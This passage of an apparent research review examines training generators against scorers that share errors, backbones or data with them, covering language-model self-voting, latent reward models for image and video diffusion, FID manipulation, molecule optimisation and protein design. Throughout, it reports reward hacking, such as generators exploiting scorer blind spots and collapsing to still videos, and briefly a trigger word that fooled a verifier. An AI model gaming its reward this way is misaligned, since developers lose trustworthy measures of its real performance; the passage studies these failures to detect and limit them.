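Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the majority answer was initially wrong on half of them. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that sampled eight responses per problem. The table gives results after 200 steps.

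| | Before training | Majority vote | Majority vote with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single response | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Problems with a right answer among 32 responses | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy when a separate scorer picks from 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

One answer had taken over on roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the initially undecided problems without the bonus, but on below 2% with it. The bonus also kept the right answer alive on many more problems, but the policy lost nearly all of its gain in single-response accuracy. The last row matters most to a developer who plans to add a better scorer later, because both kinds of training left that scorer with less to work with than the untrained model did.

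The proof covers a single question with its own parameters. When questions share parameters, training on one can change how the model ranks the answers to another. Hwang and Hwang saw this in a multiple-choice test, where the model's answers to some questions had already collapsed onto one letter and then switched to a different one. Such a switch could correct a wrong majority, but only by chance.

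A training signal can reliably correct the majority only if it depends on the content of the answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to check answers, which can displace a popular wrong one. The signal can also come from the same model if checking is much easier than answering. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression with a given value, and used each model's own verdict on its expressions as the reward. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The verdicts became less accurate early on as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered. The base version was less reliable and learned with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt.

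### When sharing between questions suppresses an error

In Ding's experiments, influence between problems was mostly harmful. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found that this influence can also remove errors. They used a fixed, faulty verifier as the scorer instead of the model's own vote, which let them control which mistakes the scorer accepted.

In one experiment, researchers trained a tiny Transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication questions. For each question, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the verifier's error rate constant. Before training, about 13% of the probability that the model gave to accepted answers was on wrong ones. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each accepted error was specific to one question. When all 64 questions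 had the same accepted wrong answer, the share rose to 16% on average, with large differences between runs. Under GRPO, it rose much more in this shared-error case, by 66 percentage points.

Training makes a wrong answer more likely on questions where the verifier accepts it and less likely where the verifier rejects it. Because the questions share parameters, each of these changes affects all of them. Training on the other 63 questions therefore counteracts an error that is accepted on only one, but nothing counteracts an error that is accepted on all 64. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each question its own copy of the network, the number of questions whose verifiers accepted an error no longer made a clear difference.

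A question on which the verifier would reject an error does little to reduce that error if the model never makes it there. The errors most likely to grow are therefore those that the model makes on many questions and the verifier accepts on most of them, as would happen with a misconception shared by the generator and scorer.

The verifier's error rate is a poor measure of this danger. One test compared two repairs to the verifier that removed the same number of false acceptances. Final accuracy was 98.7% when the repair removed the wrong answer accepted on every question, and 90.9% when it removed errors specific to single questions. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

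The result may explain why earlier studies of faulty verifiers disagree. In Zhang's coding experiment, the false acceptances had no common pattern and did not spread, whereas in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a trigger word that worked on every sum became dominant. Li, Pandey and Chen hypothesize a similar explanation. Their network had about 100,000 parameters and gave two-digit answers, and they planted the errors during its initial training. The direction of the effect also depended on the learning rate, and at high rates even errors specific to one question grew. A language model can express a misconception in different words on every question, and it is unknown whether the training updates from those questions would add up in the same way. Researchers could check this by comparing a language model's gradients on individual questions, but neither this study nor Ding's did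 so.

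## Image and video generators scored in their own latent space

Most of the loops described so far train language models. In image and video generation, the scorer can also share the compressed code the generator works in.

A latent diffusion model does not draw pixels directly. An encoder compresses each training picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder turns latents back into pictures. The generator learns to remove random noise from latents. In flow matching, a common version of the method, a noisy latent has the form

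x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

where x₀ is the clean latent, x₁ is pure noise and t lies between 0 and 1. The network receives x_t and a text prompt and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from picture to noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from noise, takes several dozen small steps in the opposite direction and decodes the result.

Reward models for images and videos usually rate the decoded pixels. Most of the recent ones are built on a vision-language model, a separately pretrained network that processes pictures and text. A latent reward model scores the latent directly, without decoding it. Developers often build it from layers of a generator that uses the same latents, so the scorer inherits that generator's pretraining.

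### Why developers score latents

Developers score in latent space mainly because it takes less memory and time. They often train these generators by calculating how each small change to a sample would alter its score, then adjusting the generator to raise the score. With a pixel scorer, this calculation has to pass back through the decoder. Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, ran out of memory when they tried this on whole videos of 81 frames. Their latent scorer handled all 81 frames in 67 gigabytes, and each training step took about 30% less time than with a pixel scorer that rated only the first frame. *FewStepRL* (2026) keeps a pixel scorer but decodes the video piece by piece, so its gradient covers only 21 of the 81 frames.

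A latent scorer can also rate unfinished samples, which matters because a video's structure and motion take shape early. In *Through the PRISM*, Wu, Po and colleagues (2026) froze the video generator Wan2.1 and trained a small scoring head on features from its first 12 blocks. The version built on the 1.3-billion-parameter generator agreed with human preferences on 76% of their own test pairs at about 95% noise, compared with 53% for the best pixel scorer. On finished videos, it led 78% to 69% on that test but trailed 73% to 77% on another.

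Early scores reduce the computation needed for best-of-n selection, since the system can drop weak candidates before finishing them. With five candidates per prompt, choosing after 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps gave slightly better results than choosing among finished videos with the best pixel scorer, and used a quarter to a third of the computation. The gains over the untuned generator were below one point on VBench, an automatic test suite for video, and choosing at random changed that score by about 0.3 points. *LatSearch* (2026) also guides its search with scores for partly denoised video.

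A generator's features already contain information about quality. Mi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1, and it separated good from bad motion with 78.8% accuracy, the same as a leading vision-language scorer. Fine-tuning the first eight blocks as well raised accuracy to about 84%. The comparison favoured the latent scorer because it was trained on labelled Wan2.1 videos like those in the test, and the vision-language scorer was not.

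The training examples seem to have mattered more than the shared backbone. The same latent scorer was only 74.4% accurate on videos from two other generators, Veo 3 and HunyuanVideo. A version with the same Wan2.1 backbone that was trained on those generators' videos reached 85.6%.

### Two image scorers built on Stable Diffusion

In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large into a scorer. They add a little noise to a clean latent and run it through the generator with the prompt. They then average the image features at four of the generator's 38 layers and feed the result to a small network that outputs a single score. They train the scorer with the Bradley-Terry formula.

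HPSv3, a scorer built on a Qwen vision-language model, is the natural comparison for DiT-Reward because both learned from the same mixture of human preferences. DiT-Reward was 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points more accurate on four benchmarks. It took 54 milliseconds per image instead of 89 when it scored latents directly. Even with the generator's layers frozen and only the small network trained, it was 72.3% accurate on the newest benchmark, compared with 77.6% after full fine-tuning.

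The team then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with GRPO against each scorer, keeping the prompts and training settings the same. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rated the images on a ten-point scale every 60 steps. The table gives the average rating over 18 checkpoints.

| Outside judge | Before training | Trained on HPSv3 | Trained on DiT-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 7.18 | 7.41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.53 | 6.61 | 7.02 |

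Training with the related scorer therefore produced better images on average, and both judges preferred them at every checkpoint. But those images followed the prompt slightly less well, and the DiT-Reward score kept rising after the outside ratings had peaked. Visible reward hacking appeared around step 1,020 with both scorers, so the common origin neither hastened nor prevented it in this comparison. HPSv3 led the generator to use excessive saturation and contrast, while DiT-Reward led it to produce muted colours and faces that did not belong in the picture.

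Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing a related scorer with an unrelated one. The scorers also differ in architecture, pretraining task and whether they take pixels as input, so the result cannot be attributed to origin alone. The judges were unrelated to both scorers, but they were language models, and no people rated the images produced after training.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a similar scorer, DiNa-LRM, on the first 12 layers of the smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They train it on noisy latents and make each comparison count for less as the noise increases. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected images, the modelled probability of the rater's choice is

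Φ((r⁺ − r⁻) / √(2(2t² + 0.01)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 0.5 points thus implies near-certainty on clean images, 73% at t = 0.4 and 62% at t = 0.8. Compared with a fixed allowance for uncertainty, this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 70.7% to 71.5%. Combining features from three noise levels brought it to 72.5%, still below HPSv3's 74.8%.

DiNa-LRM worked better as a training signal than its accuracy would suggest. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on its gradient for 150 steps, the reward rose, and so did PickScore, a scorer from a different model family that was not used in training. PickScore rose faster than when HPSv3 supplied the gradient, and peak memory use was about half as high. DiNa-LRM also worked for the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 model, which uses compatible latents, so the generator and scorer did not need identical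 backbones.

In longer reinforcement-learning runs, PickScore levelled off or fell. The generator began to add people to scenes whose prompts did not mention them and drifted towards an anime style. Stray people or faces thus appeared with both scorers built on Stable Diffusion 3.5, whereas with HPSv3, which was trained on much the same preference data, the main flaw was garish colours. This pattern fits the evidence from text that a scorer's base model shapes its errors, but it was found by inspecting images, not by counting flaws. Liu and colleagues also warn that a latent scorer may miss flaws visible only in the decoded pixels.

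### Collapse against a fixed latent scorer

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator, the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1, against a scorer built on the generator's own backbone. The scoring head pools features from the backbone's eighth block and converts them into a score between 0 and 1. The head learns from pairs of videos in which one is preferred, then stays fixed while the generator follows the gradient of the score.

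Without any restraint, the reward approached 0.95 within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur by step 15, showed grid-like patterns by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100.

The team then added an anchor, which keeps training the generator on its original denoising task with real videos. This slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the table, motion is the percentage of generated videos that are not essentially still, and imaging quality is a VBench measure of picture quality.

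| Step | Training reward | Scorer's average for real videos | Scorer's average for generated videos | Motion | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 0.551 | 0.666 | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 0.554 | 0.753 | 54.2 | 67.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 0.540 | 0.781 | 27.8 | 64.2 |

The scorer rated generated videos above real ones even before training. A constant bonus would cancel out, but this one doubled from 0.12 to 0.24 as the videos became worse.

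The two runs failed in different ways. The grid patterns in the unanchored run are ordinary reward hacking, because the starting generator did not produce them. Still videos, however, already made up about a third of its output, and training raised that share to nearly three-quarters. This is a shared blind spot. VBench's consistency measures did not detect it either, and they rose during training because a video in which nothing moves is perfectly consistent from frame to frame.

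The type of damage varied between runs. Another run against a fixed scorer kept nearly all its motion at step 500 but lost almost eight points of imaging quality. Su and colleagues also plot an anchored run whose reward shows no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates.

Other evidence supports the view that restraints mainly delay reward hacking. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compares image generators trained with and without a KL penalty and finds similar hacking once they reach similar rewards.

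### Refitting the scorer

Su and colleagues attribute the collapse to the generator producing videos unlike those the scorer was trained on. After the generator was trained against the fixed scorer, generated and real videos formed almost completely separate clusters in the scorer's feature space. The scorer gave uniformly high scores to the generated cluster, although it had seen no training examples in that region.

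Their remedy, CoRe, keeps retraining the head. For every generator update, the head takes ten training steps on fresh samples. With ℓ for the head's raw score, before its conversion to the 0–1 scale, it minimises

softplus(ℓ_generated − ℓ_good) + 0.5 · softplus(ℓ_bad − ℓ_good)

where softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z), and "good" and "bad" are the preferred and rejected real videos for the same prompt. These are two Bradley-Terry comparisons. The first teaches the head to rank a good real video above the generator's current output. The second stops it from learning only to tell real from generated, since both videos in that comparison are real.

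The generator is also trained to match the score of the good real video rather than to maximize its own score. In 44% of updates it had already matched that score, so the reward had no effect. Another term, the kernel anchor, moves the generated video's features towards those of the real one. The original denoising task remains as an anchor.

Refitting therefore needs no new human labels, whereas Meta collected new comparisons before each round of tuning. But the method assumes that a good real video is better than whatever the generator currently produces.

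The ablations remove or change parts of the method to show how much each contributes. The average covers six VBench measures, including the two shown.

| Version | Motion | Imaging quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Refitting with a fixed high target, step 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| The same run, step 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
| Refitting with a target set by real videos | 69.4 | 65.9 | 80.8 |
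| The same with the kernel anchor, two settings | 81.9 and 84.7 | 61.2 and 61.5 | 81.0 and 81.4 |
| CoRe, main reported result | 86.7 | 64.4 | 84.1 |

CoRe kept the generator from drifting toward still videos, but it didn't protect image quality. Its imaging quality score of 64.4 is about the same as that of the anchored run after 1,000 steps against a fixed scorer. On the full VBench suite, CoRe raised the total from 83.96 to 84.92, but in the detailed list of runs, the two with all of CoRe's parts average no more than the untrained generator. VBench, like the older Fréchet Inception Distance for images, relies on neural networks unrelated to the scoring head, but Su and colleagues report no human ratings.

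*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already describes a compact latent scorer for video that developers can either keep fixed or retrain in turn with the generator. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*, try to limit the damage differently, with a scorer that also estimates how uncertain each score is, so that the generator can rely less on doubtful ones. This can help only where the estimated uncertainty is high, and it may be low for errors that the scorer accepts because it shares a blind spot with the generator.

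### What the shared backbone contributed

The collapse happened partly because the generator's samples moved away from the scorer's training data, but the ablations suggest this isn't the whole explanation. Refitting the scorer's head on the latest samples gives it the training examples it lacked. Yet with a fixed high target, the refitted scorer still drove the generator to produce motionless videos. According to Su and colleagues, the refitted head could barely tell real videos from generated ones and scored both at about 0.55. The generator could never reach the target of 0.9, so the reward kept pushing it at every step.

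Su and colleagues also suggest that the shared backbone makes the problem worse. The gradient reaches the generator through the same features that the head takes as input, with no decoder in between. Updating the generator can also change those features, so training might raise the score by changing how the features represent a video instead of improving the video. The paper mentions both a frozen reward model and a frozen head, so it is unclear whether the features could change in the fixed-scorer runs. If they did, the change didn't inflate all scores, because the average for real videos hardly moved.

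Sharing a backbone plausibly plays a part, but no ablation isolates its effect by comparing a shared backbone with a separate one. The team varied the generator's objective, the depth at which the head reads the backbone, the learning rate and the number of noise levels. Depth alone made a large difference. With a head on block 8, motion stayed above 30% for 850 updates, compared with 290 for a head on block 16. Both heads share the generator's backbone, so sharing alone cannot explain that gap.

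An experiment could train the same generator against three equally accurate scorers: a head on the generator's live backbone, a head on a frozen copy of that backbone, and a head on an unrelated generator that uses the same latents. The difference in results between the first two would measure the effect of changing features, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of common pretraining.

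Related studies suggest that sharing a latent space is not enough to cause collapse. Mi and colleagues also trained a generator against a fixed latent scorer built from its own early blocks, with a similar anchor, and motion on 72 VBench prompts rose from 68.1% to 76.4%. In 2,250 comparisons, 30 people preferred its videos to those from three other training methods. That generator was ten times as large as the one in CoRe, and professional annotators had labelled the scorer's training videos specifically for quality of motion, which reduces the reward for producing static videos.

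Wu and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter video generator Wan2.1 against two scorers built from the same model. One kept the backbone frozen, and the other fine-tuned all of it on preference data. The fully fine-tuned scorer was slightly more accurate on familiar test videos (78.4% against 77.9%) but much less accurate on a different benchmark (63.2% against 72.9%). Training against the fully fine-tuned scorer produced blurry, washed-out frames, while training against the frozen one kept them sharp. The frozen scorer stayed closer to the generator's original features and was safer to train against, probably because it generalised better to unfamiliar videos.

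A scorer doesn't need to share the generator's backbone to tolerate still videos, either. Wu and colleagues noticed that pixel scorers built on vision-language models also tended to select nearly static videos.

### Reward hacking with unrelated scorers

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* how much damage scorers can do even when they are not built on the generator. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro against three scorers: HPS, which predicts human preferences; Grounding DINO, which detects objects; and ORM, a multimodal language model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt.

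Training on HPS produced oversaturated colours, and training on either of the other two scorers produced plain scenes centred on single objects. All three also led to the same structural faults, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. Training on HPS and Grounding DINO together reduced the scorers' individual biases but not these faults.

To find out why, the team collected 202 pairs of images, each pair for the same prompt, with a structural fault in only one image. A scorer choosing at random would be right half the time, and a tie counted as half a correct answer.

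| Scorer | Preferred the sound image | Tied | Preferred the faulty image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

Grounding DINO and ORM gave most pairs identical scores, so they would neither reward nor correct most of these faults. HPS often ranked the faulty image higher. The faults persisted under scorers that had different designs and training tasks and were not built from Janus-Pro. A generator and scorer can evidently share a blind spot because nobody trained the scorer to detect the error.

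The collapse in CoRe's experiments came within 100 updates, whereas HPS training ran for about 1,200 steps before its measurements began to collapse. The speeds are not comparable, because Su and colleagues followed the score's gradient directly, while Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a different kind of generator.

Hong and colleagues corrected the faults by adding ArtifactReward, a scorer trained to find them. They made it by automatically refining the instructions for a Qwen vision-language model, using about 200 labelled images. It was 80% accurate on the pairs. Training the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on HPS alone lowered its realism score, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.55 to 0.47, while training it on both scorers raised the score to 0.66. ArtifactReward helped because people had labelled the error that the other scorers missed.

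## Evaluation that shares features or data with the generator

In many of the experiments so far, researchers could judge a scorer only by comparing it with another model. They have better checks for pictures, drug molecules and proteins. People can look at a picture, chemists can assess or make a molecule, and a laboratory can test whether a protein binds to its target. These checks can reveal errors that the generator and scorer share, but they are expensive, and several of the studies below use another model instead.

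### Image features from ImageNet

For years the standard measure of an image generator was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It relies on Inception-V3, a network that learned to sort the photographs in the ImageNet collection into classes. Just before the network assigns a class, it represents the picture as 2,048 numbers, known as features. Researchers typically compute the features of 50,000 real and 50,000 generated pictures and summarise each set by its mean μ and covariance Σ. The distance between the real set (r) and the generated set (g) is

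FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower is better.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, examined how much of the distance reflects visual quality. They first mapped which parts of a generated picture affect the distance most. In pictures of faces, these were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so the features respond to whatever else in the picture resembles a class, such as a seat belt or a bow tie.

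The team then tried to lower the FID without improving the generator, StyleGAN2. In one test, they chose generated pictures so that Inception-V3 assigned the same proportion to each class as it did for real pictures. In a second test, they generated 250,000 pictures, weighted each one's chance of being drawn to minimise the FID, and drew 50,000. To check whether the pictures had improved, they recomputed the distance with features from three other networks. The table gives the results for faces. Only the percentage changes are comparable between rows.

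| Source of the features | Random pictures | Classes matched | All features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 (standard FID) | 5.30 | 4.70 (−11%) | 1.78 (−66%) |
| ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier | 6.11 | 5.59 (−9%) | 3.85 (−37%) |
| SwAV, trained without class labels | 1.42 | 1.41 (−1%) | 1.24 (−13%) |
| CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions | 2.76 | 2.74 (−1%) | 2.64 (−4%) |

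The chosen pictures showed no obvious improvement, although a 66% drop would normally be a major advance. Visible flaws were about as common in the pictures the method favoured as in those it avoided. On four other image collections, matching all the features lowered the FID by 42% to 72% and the CLIP version by 5% to 11%.

The ResNet-50 result is the most relevant to shared errors. ResNet-50 has a different architecture from Inception-V3, and the team did not use it to choose the pictures. Yet its scores still showed over half of an improvement that people could hardly see, because both networks had learned the same classes. A researcher who used it as a second check would have been too confident in the improvement.

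In these tests the team manipulated the metric on purpose. The same thing can happen by accident in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where a generator learns to fool a discriminator, a scorer that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. Projected FastGAN builds its discriminator on EfficientNet, a network pretrained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 at roughly equal FID and similar variety. Projected FastGAN's faces had many more distortions, and an earlier study had found that people preferred StyleGAN2's faces. The CLIP version of the distance matched this preference. It was about 40% lower (better) for StyleGAN2, so CLIP features can reflect a real difference in quality.

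The team attributes the result to information about ImageNet classes leaking from the discriminator into the generator, which learned to reproduce the details that FID measures. FID wasn't used in training, so a metric can lose its independence merely by sharing training data with the scorer inside the loop. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, since the two generators also have different architectures. A cleaner test would train one generator twice, changing only the data used to pretrain its discriminator.

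Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following a single training run or comparing small changes to one model. They advise checking any larger comparison with features that did not come from an ImageNet classifier. FID also depends on the implementation of Inception-V3. Switching from the TensorFlow version to the PyTorch version lowered StyleGAN2's FID from 5.30 to 3.69, a bigger change than class matching produced.

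The recent image and video studies in the previous section relied more on other measures, including VBench for video, and preference-trained scorers and language-model judges for images. These can overlap too. HPSv3 and ArtifactReward, for example, are both built on Qwen vision-language models, so they may miss the same errors. CLIP features are not neutral for every generator either, because Stable Diffusion models process prompts with CLIP text encoders.

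### Reusing bias and misspecification bias

The quality of a drug molecule depends on properties that take laboratory work to measure. Developers therefore train a predictor on molecules with known measurements, optimise a generator against it, and often report the predictor's score for the generated molecules as the result. Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, split the error in that result into two parts.

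Let f̂ be the predictor trained on the N available molecules, and let f∞ be the same kind of predictor trained on unlimited data from the same source. Let J(G, f) be the average score that f gives to molecules from generator G, and let J*(G) be their true average. Then, averaged over the datasets that might have been collected,

J(G, f̂) − J*(G) = [J(G, f̂) − J(G, f∞)] + [J(G, f∞) − J*(G)]

The first bracket is the reusing bias, which arises because the generator learns to exploit chance patterns in the dataset, and a predictor trained on the same dataset cannot distinguish them from real ones. The second bracket is the misspecification bias, the error that would remain with unlimited data because the predictor cannot represent the true property everywhere and is least reliable on molecules unlike those in its training data. For example, if the predictor's average is 8.0, the average under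 f∞ is 7.7 and the true average is 7.1, the reusing bias is 0.3 and the misspecification bias is 0.6.

The reusing bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. Kajino and colleagues prove that if f̂ equals f∞ on average and the generator fully maximises its score, this bias is never negative, so it can only overstate the generator's performance. The misspecification bias may not shrink with more data, and it tends to grow as the generator moves away from known molecules.

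The team measured both biases with a generator that combined commercially available chemicals through known reactions to make molecules intended to block CCR5, a receptor on human cells. With 128 training molecules, the misspecification bias was about twice the reusing bias. The generators came out much alike whichever sample they learned from, so little of the reusing bias came from using the sample twice. Most of it came from the sample's small size, which is why the paper's full term is "reuse-and-finiteness bias".

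The "true" property in this experiment was the output of a predictor trained on a large database of measurements. This let the team estimate both biases, using a predictor trained on a separate sample of 100,000 molecules in place of f∞. The sizes of the biases may differ when the true values come from a laboratory.

Kajino and colleagues show that holding back part of the data to train a second predictor for the final evaluation works less well than holding out data does in ordinary machine learning. The held-back data must train a whole new predictor, whose own small-sample errors are of the same order (1/N) as the bias it is meant to reveal. A bootstrap does better, leaving an error of order 1/N². It draws new datasets from the original one with replacement, retrains the generator and the predictor on each, and measures how much the retrained predictor overrates its generator compared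 with the original predictor. In the experiment, the bootstrap underestimated the reusing bias but still corrected part of it.

Neither method removes the misspecification bias, because every predictor has the same design and was trained on the same kind of data. Keeping the generator close to known molecules did reduce the bias, but it also produced worse molecules. The KL penalty in language models involves the same trade-off.

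Even a score that looks like a calculation can have these biases. Many studies have optimised logP, which measures how readily a substance dissolves in an oily liquid compared with water. Kajino and colleagues point out that standard software computes logP using a linear model fitted to laboratory measurements. Generators have raised this score by producing unrealistic molecules far from those in the data.

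*Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, treats flawed scores from a predictor as a fairly contained problem when developers use them only to rank finished molecules, and as a larger one when developers optimise the generator against them.

### Control scorers for molecules

In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) looked for this kind of exploitation with control scorers, which rate the generator's molecules but have no influence on its training. They used three sets of molecules tested against the proteins EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2, and divided each set in half. Each scorer was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that classed a molecule as active.

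| Scorer | Training data | Random seed | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation scorer | First half | A | Guides the generator |
| Model control | First half | B | Reveals quirks of one particular forest |
| Data control | Second half | Any | Reveals quirks of one half of the data |

For all three generators tested, the optimisation score rose well above both control scores, which sometimes fell while the optimisation score was still rising. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting biases of the scorer and its data. They suggested stopping optimisation once the control scores stop improving.

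Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, replied that the scorers had disagreed from the start. Each of the three datasets had only 667 to 842 molecules, 40 to 140 of them active. When the team set aside a tenth of each dataset before training the scorers, the optimisation and data-control scores differed by about 0.3 on the held-out molecules with the highest optimisation scores. For EGFR, molecules with optimisation scores between 0.5 and 0.6 had data-control scores below 0.2. A generator that made ordinary molecules with high optimisation scores would have produced the same gap.

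Langevin and colleagues used the held-out molecules to estimate the range of control scores to expect at each optimisation score. The control scores during generation did not fall below that range. This was a lenient test, because the range covered 95% of individual molecules, and an average can drop substantially and still be within it.

In their second, more convincing test, they set up two tasks in which the scorers agreed beforehand. They did this in one task by splitting pairs of similar molecules between the halves, and in the other by making the forests less sensitive to single examples. The gap between the optimisation and control scores then largely disappeared. But they had also started the generators from held-out molecules instead of a random selection from a large database, so better scorers may not be the only reason. They acknowledge that generators may still exploit biases.

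A control scorer can detect only errors that it does not share with the optimisation scorer. In both of the new tasks, one generator still produced molecules that no chemist would choose, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. The control scorers rated these molecules about as highly as the optimisation scorer did. All three scorers used the same kind of data and described each molecule by the same 1,024-bit record of its small substructures. Their agreement is little evidence that a molecule is stable or possible to make, because none had been trained to predict either property. Such a molecule might even be active, in which case the scorer is right about activity but the objective is incomplete.

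A physical calculation can provide a more independent check. Subramanian, Greenman and colleagues (2023), in *Automated patent extraction powers generative modeling in focused chemical spaces*, trained generators on molecules from patents. For one task, they wanted molecules that absorb low-energy light. Calculating this property from quantum mechanics was slow, so they optimised against a neural network trained on calculated values for molecules from the same patents. The optimisation worked poorly. Reinforcement learning found molecules that the network scored well, but the quantum calculation showed that those scores were wrong. On another task, where the score was an exactly computable similarity to a known drug, optimisation could work well. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the scorer may not be the only reason for the different results.

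### Self-consistency in protein design

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Designers often want a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target such as a receptor or a virus. A common procedure has four steps:

1. A generator proposes the shape of the protein's backbone.
2. A second network, usually ProteinMPNN, writes amino-acid sequences that should fold into that shape.
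3. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold predicts a shape from each sequence alone or together with the target.
4. The system compares the predicted shape with the intended one and discards designs that differ too much.

A design that passes is called self-consistent. The usual measure is the root-mean-square distance between corresponding atoms after the two shapes are aligned. In *ProtDBench*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) set the limit at 2.5 ångströms, about the width of one or two atoms. Most procedures also require a high confidence score from the predictor, especially where the binder meets its target.

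Self-consistency tests whether the predictor agrees with the generator, not whether the protein actually folds as designed. Both models are usually trained on the Protein Data Bank, the public collection of measured structures, and some share much more. RFdiffusion, for example, is a structure predictor retrained to generate backbones. "Hallucination" methods have no separate generator. One of them, BindCraft, repeatedly changes a sequence to raise AlphaFold 2's confidence in it. If AlphaFold 2 is then used to select the finished designs, the same network has both guided the search and scored the result.

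ProtDBench uses laboratory results to test how well structure predictors work as verifiers. Its main dataset contains 1,385 designs that bound to one of nine targets and 478,391 that did not, a success rate of 0.3%. An older, energy-based method produced these designs, and no version of AlphaFold filtered them before laboratory testing, so the results include designs that a predictor would have rejected.

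For each target, Liu and colleagues kept the 1% of designs in which a predictor was most confident and counted how many had bound. Newer predictors modelled on AlphaFold 3 did better than an AlphaFold 2 version on most targets, but none was best on all of them. The predictors' selections contained largely different binders, with few binders appearing in all of them, and combining the selections recovered many more binders on several targets.

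The language-model judges in earlier sections, by contrast, repeated most of one another's confident errors. Models can evidently learn from much the same data and still disagree. But the overlap analysis counts only real binders, so it measures which of them the predictors miss. A training loop amplifies false acceptances, and two predictors that miss different binders could still accept the same non-binders.

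Liu and colleagues warn that success rates may be too optimistic when the verifier is related to the design method, particularly for hallucination methods. A search guided by a predictor's confidence may end in sequences that score well for no biological reason, and these sequences may also pass a related predictor, even if it is a different version. The team calls this plausible and leaves a systematic test to future work.

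The benchmark's comparison of design methods shows why such a test is needed. Its default verifier is AlphaFold 2 with thresholds that BindCraft's developers proposed. For the target EGFR, 9.9% of BindCraft's sequences passed, compared with at most 0.2% for each of five diffusion methods. BindCraft restarts weak candidates before finishing them, which may explain part of the difference. BoltzDesign-1, a hallucination method guided by a different predictor, had a pass rate of 3.0%, so any advantage does not require the generator and verifier to use the same network. But on another target, VirB8, the best diffusion method had a pass rate of 45.8%, compared with 16.0% for BindCraft. No laboratory tested these designs, so the pass rates cannot show which method makes more real binders.

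Designs made entirely of helices scored better than designs made mainly of flat sheets with almost every method and target. This was true whether the scores came from AlphaFold 2 or Protenix, an open model patterned on AlphaFold 3. Helical designs may really be easier to get right, or the two predictors may share a bias towards them. A generator trained on these scores would move towards helices in either case, and replacing one predictor with the other would not reveal a shared bias.

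Memorisation could inflate self-consistency further. Suppose a generator reproduces a structure from the Protein Data Bank with small changes. The predictor has probably learned from that structure too, so it is likely to recover the shape with high confidence. The design may well fold as intended, but its score is weak evidence of how the generator would do on a new kind of protein. ProtDBench measures how much the successful designs differ from one another, but each could still be close to a known protein. *Generative machine learning for protein design* (Wanasekara, Wagle and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 methods, includes design beyond well-represented protein families among the field's current limitations.

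Renz and colleagues showed that near-copies can pass a standard benchmark for generators of small molecules. They built a deliberately trivial generator that inserts one carbon atom into a known molecule, and the benchmark counted the results as new. The trivial generator also scored 0.87 on the Fréchet ChemNet Distance, which applies the idea of FID to molecules and here runs from 0 to 1 (best). That score was higher than those of four of the five published generators in the comparison.

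### Laboratory results for selected binders

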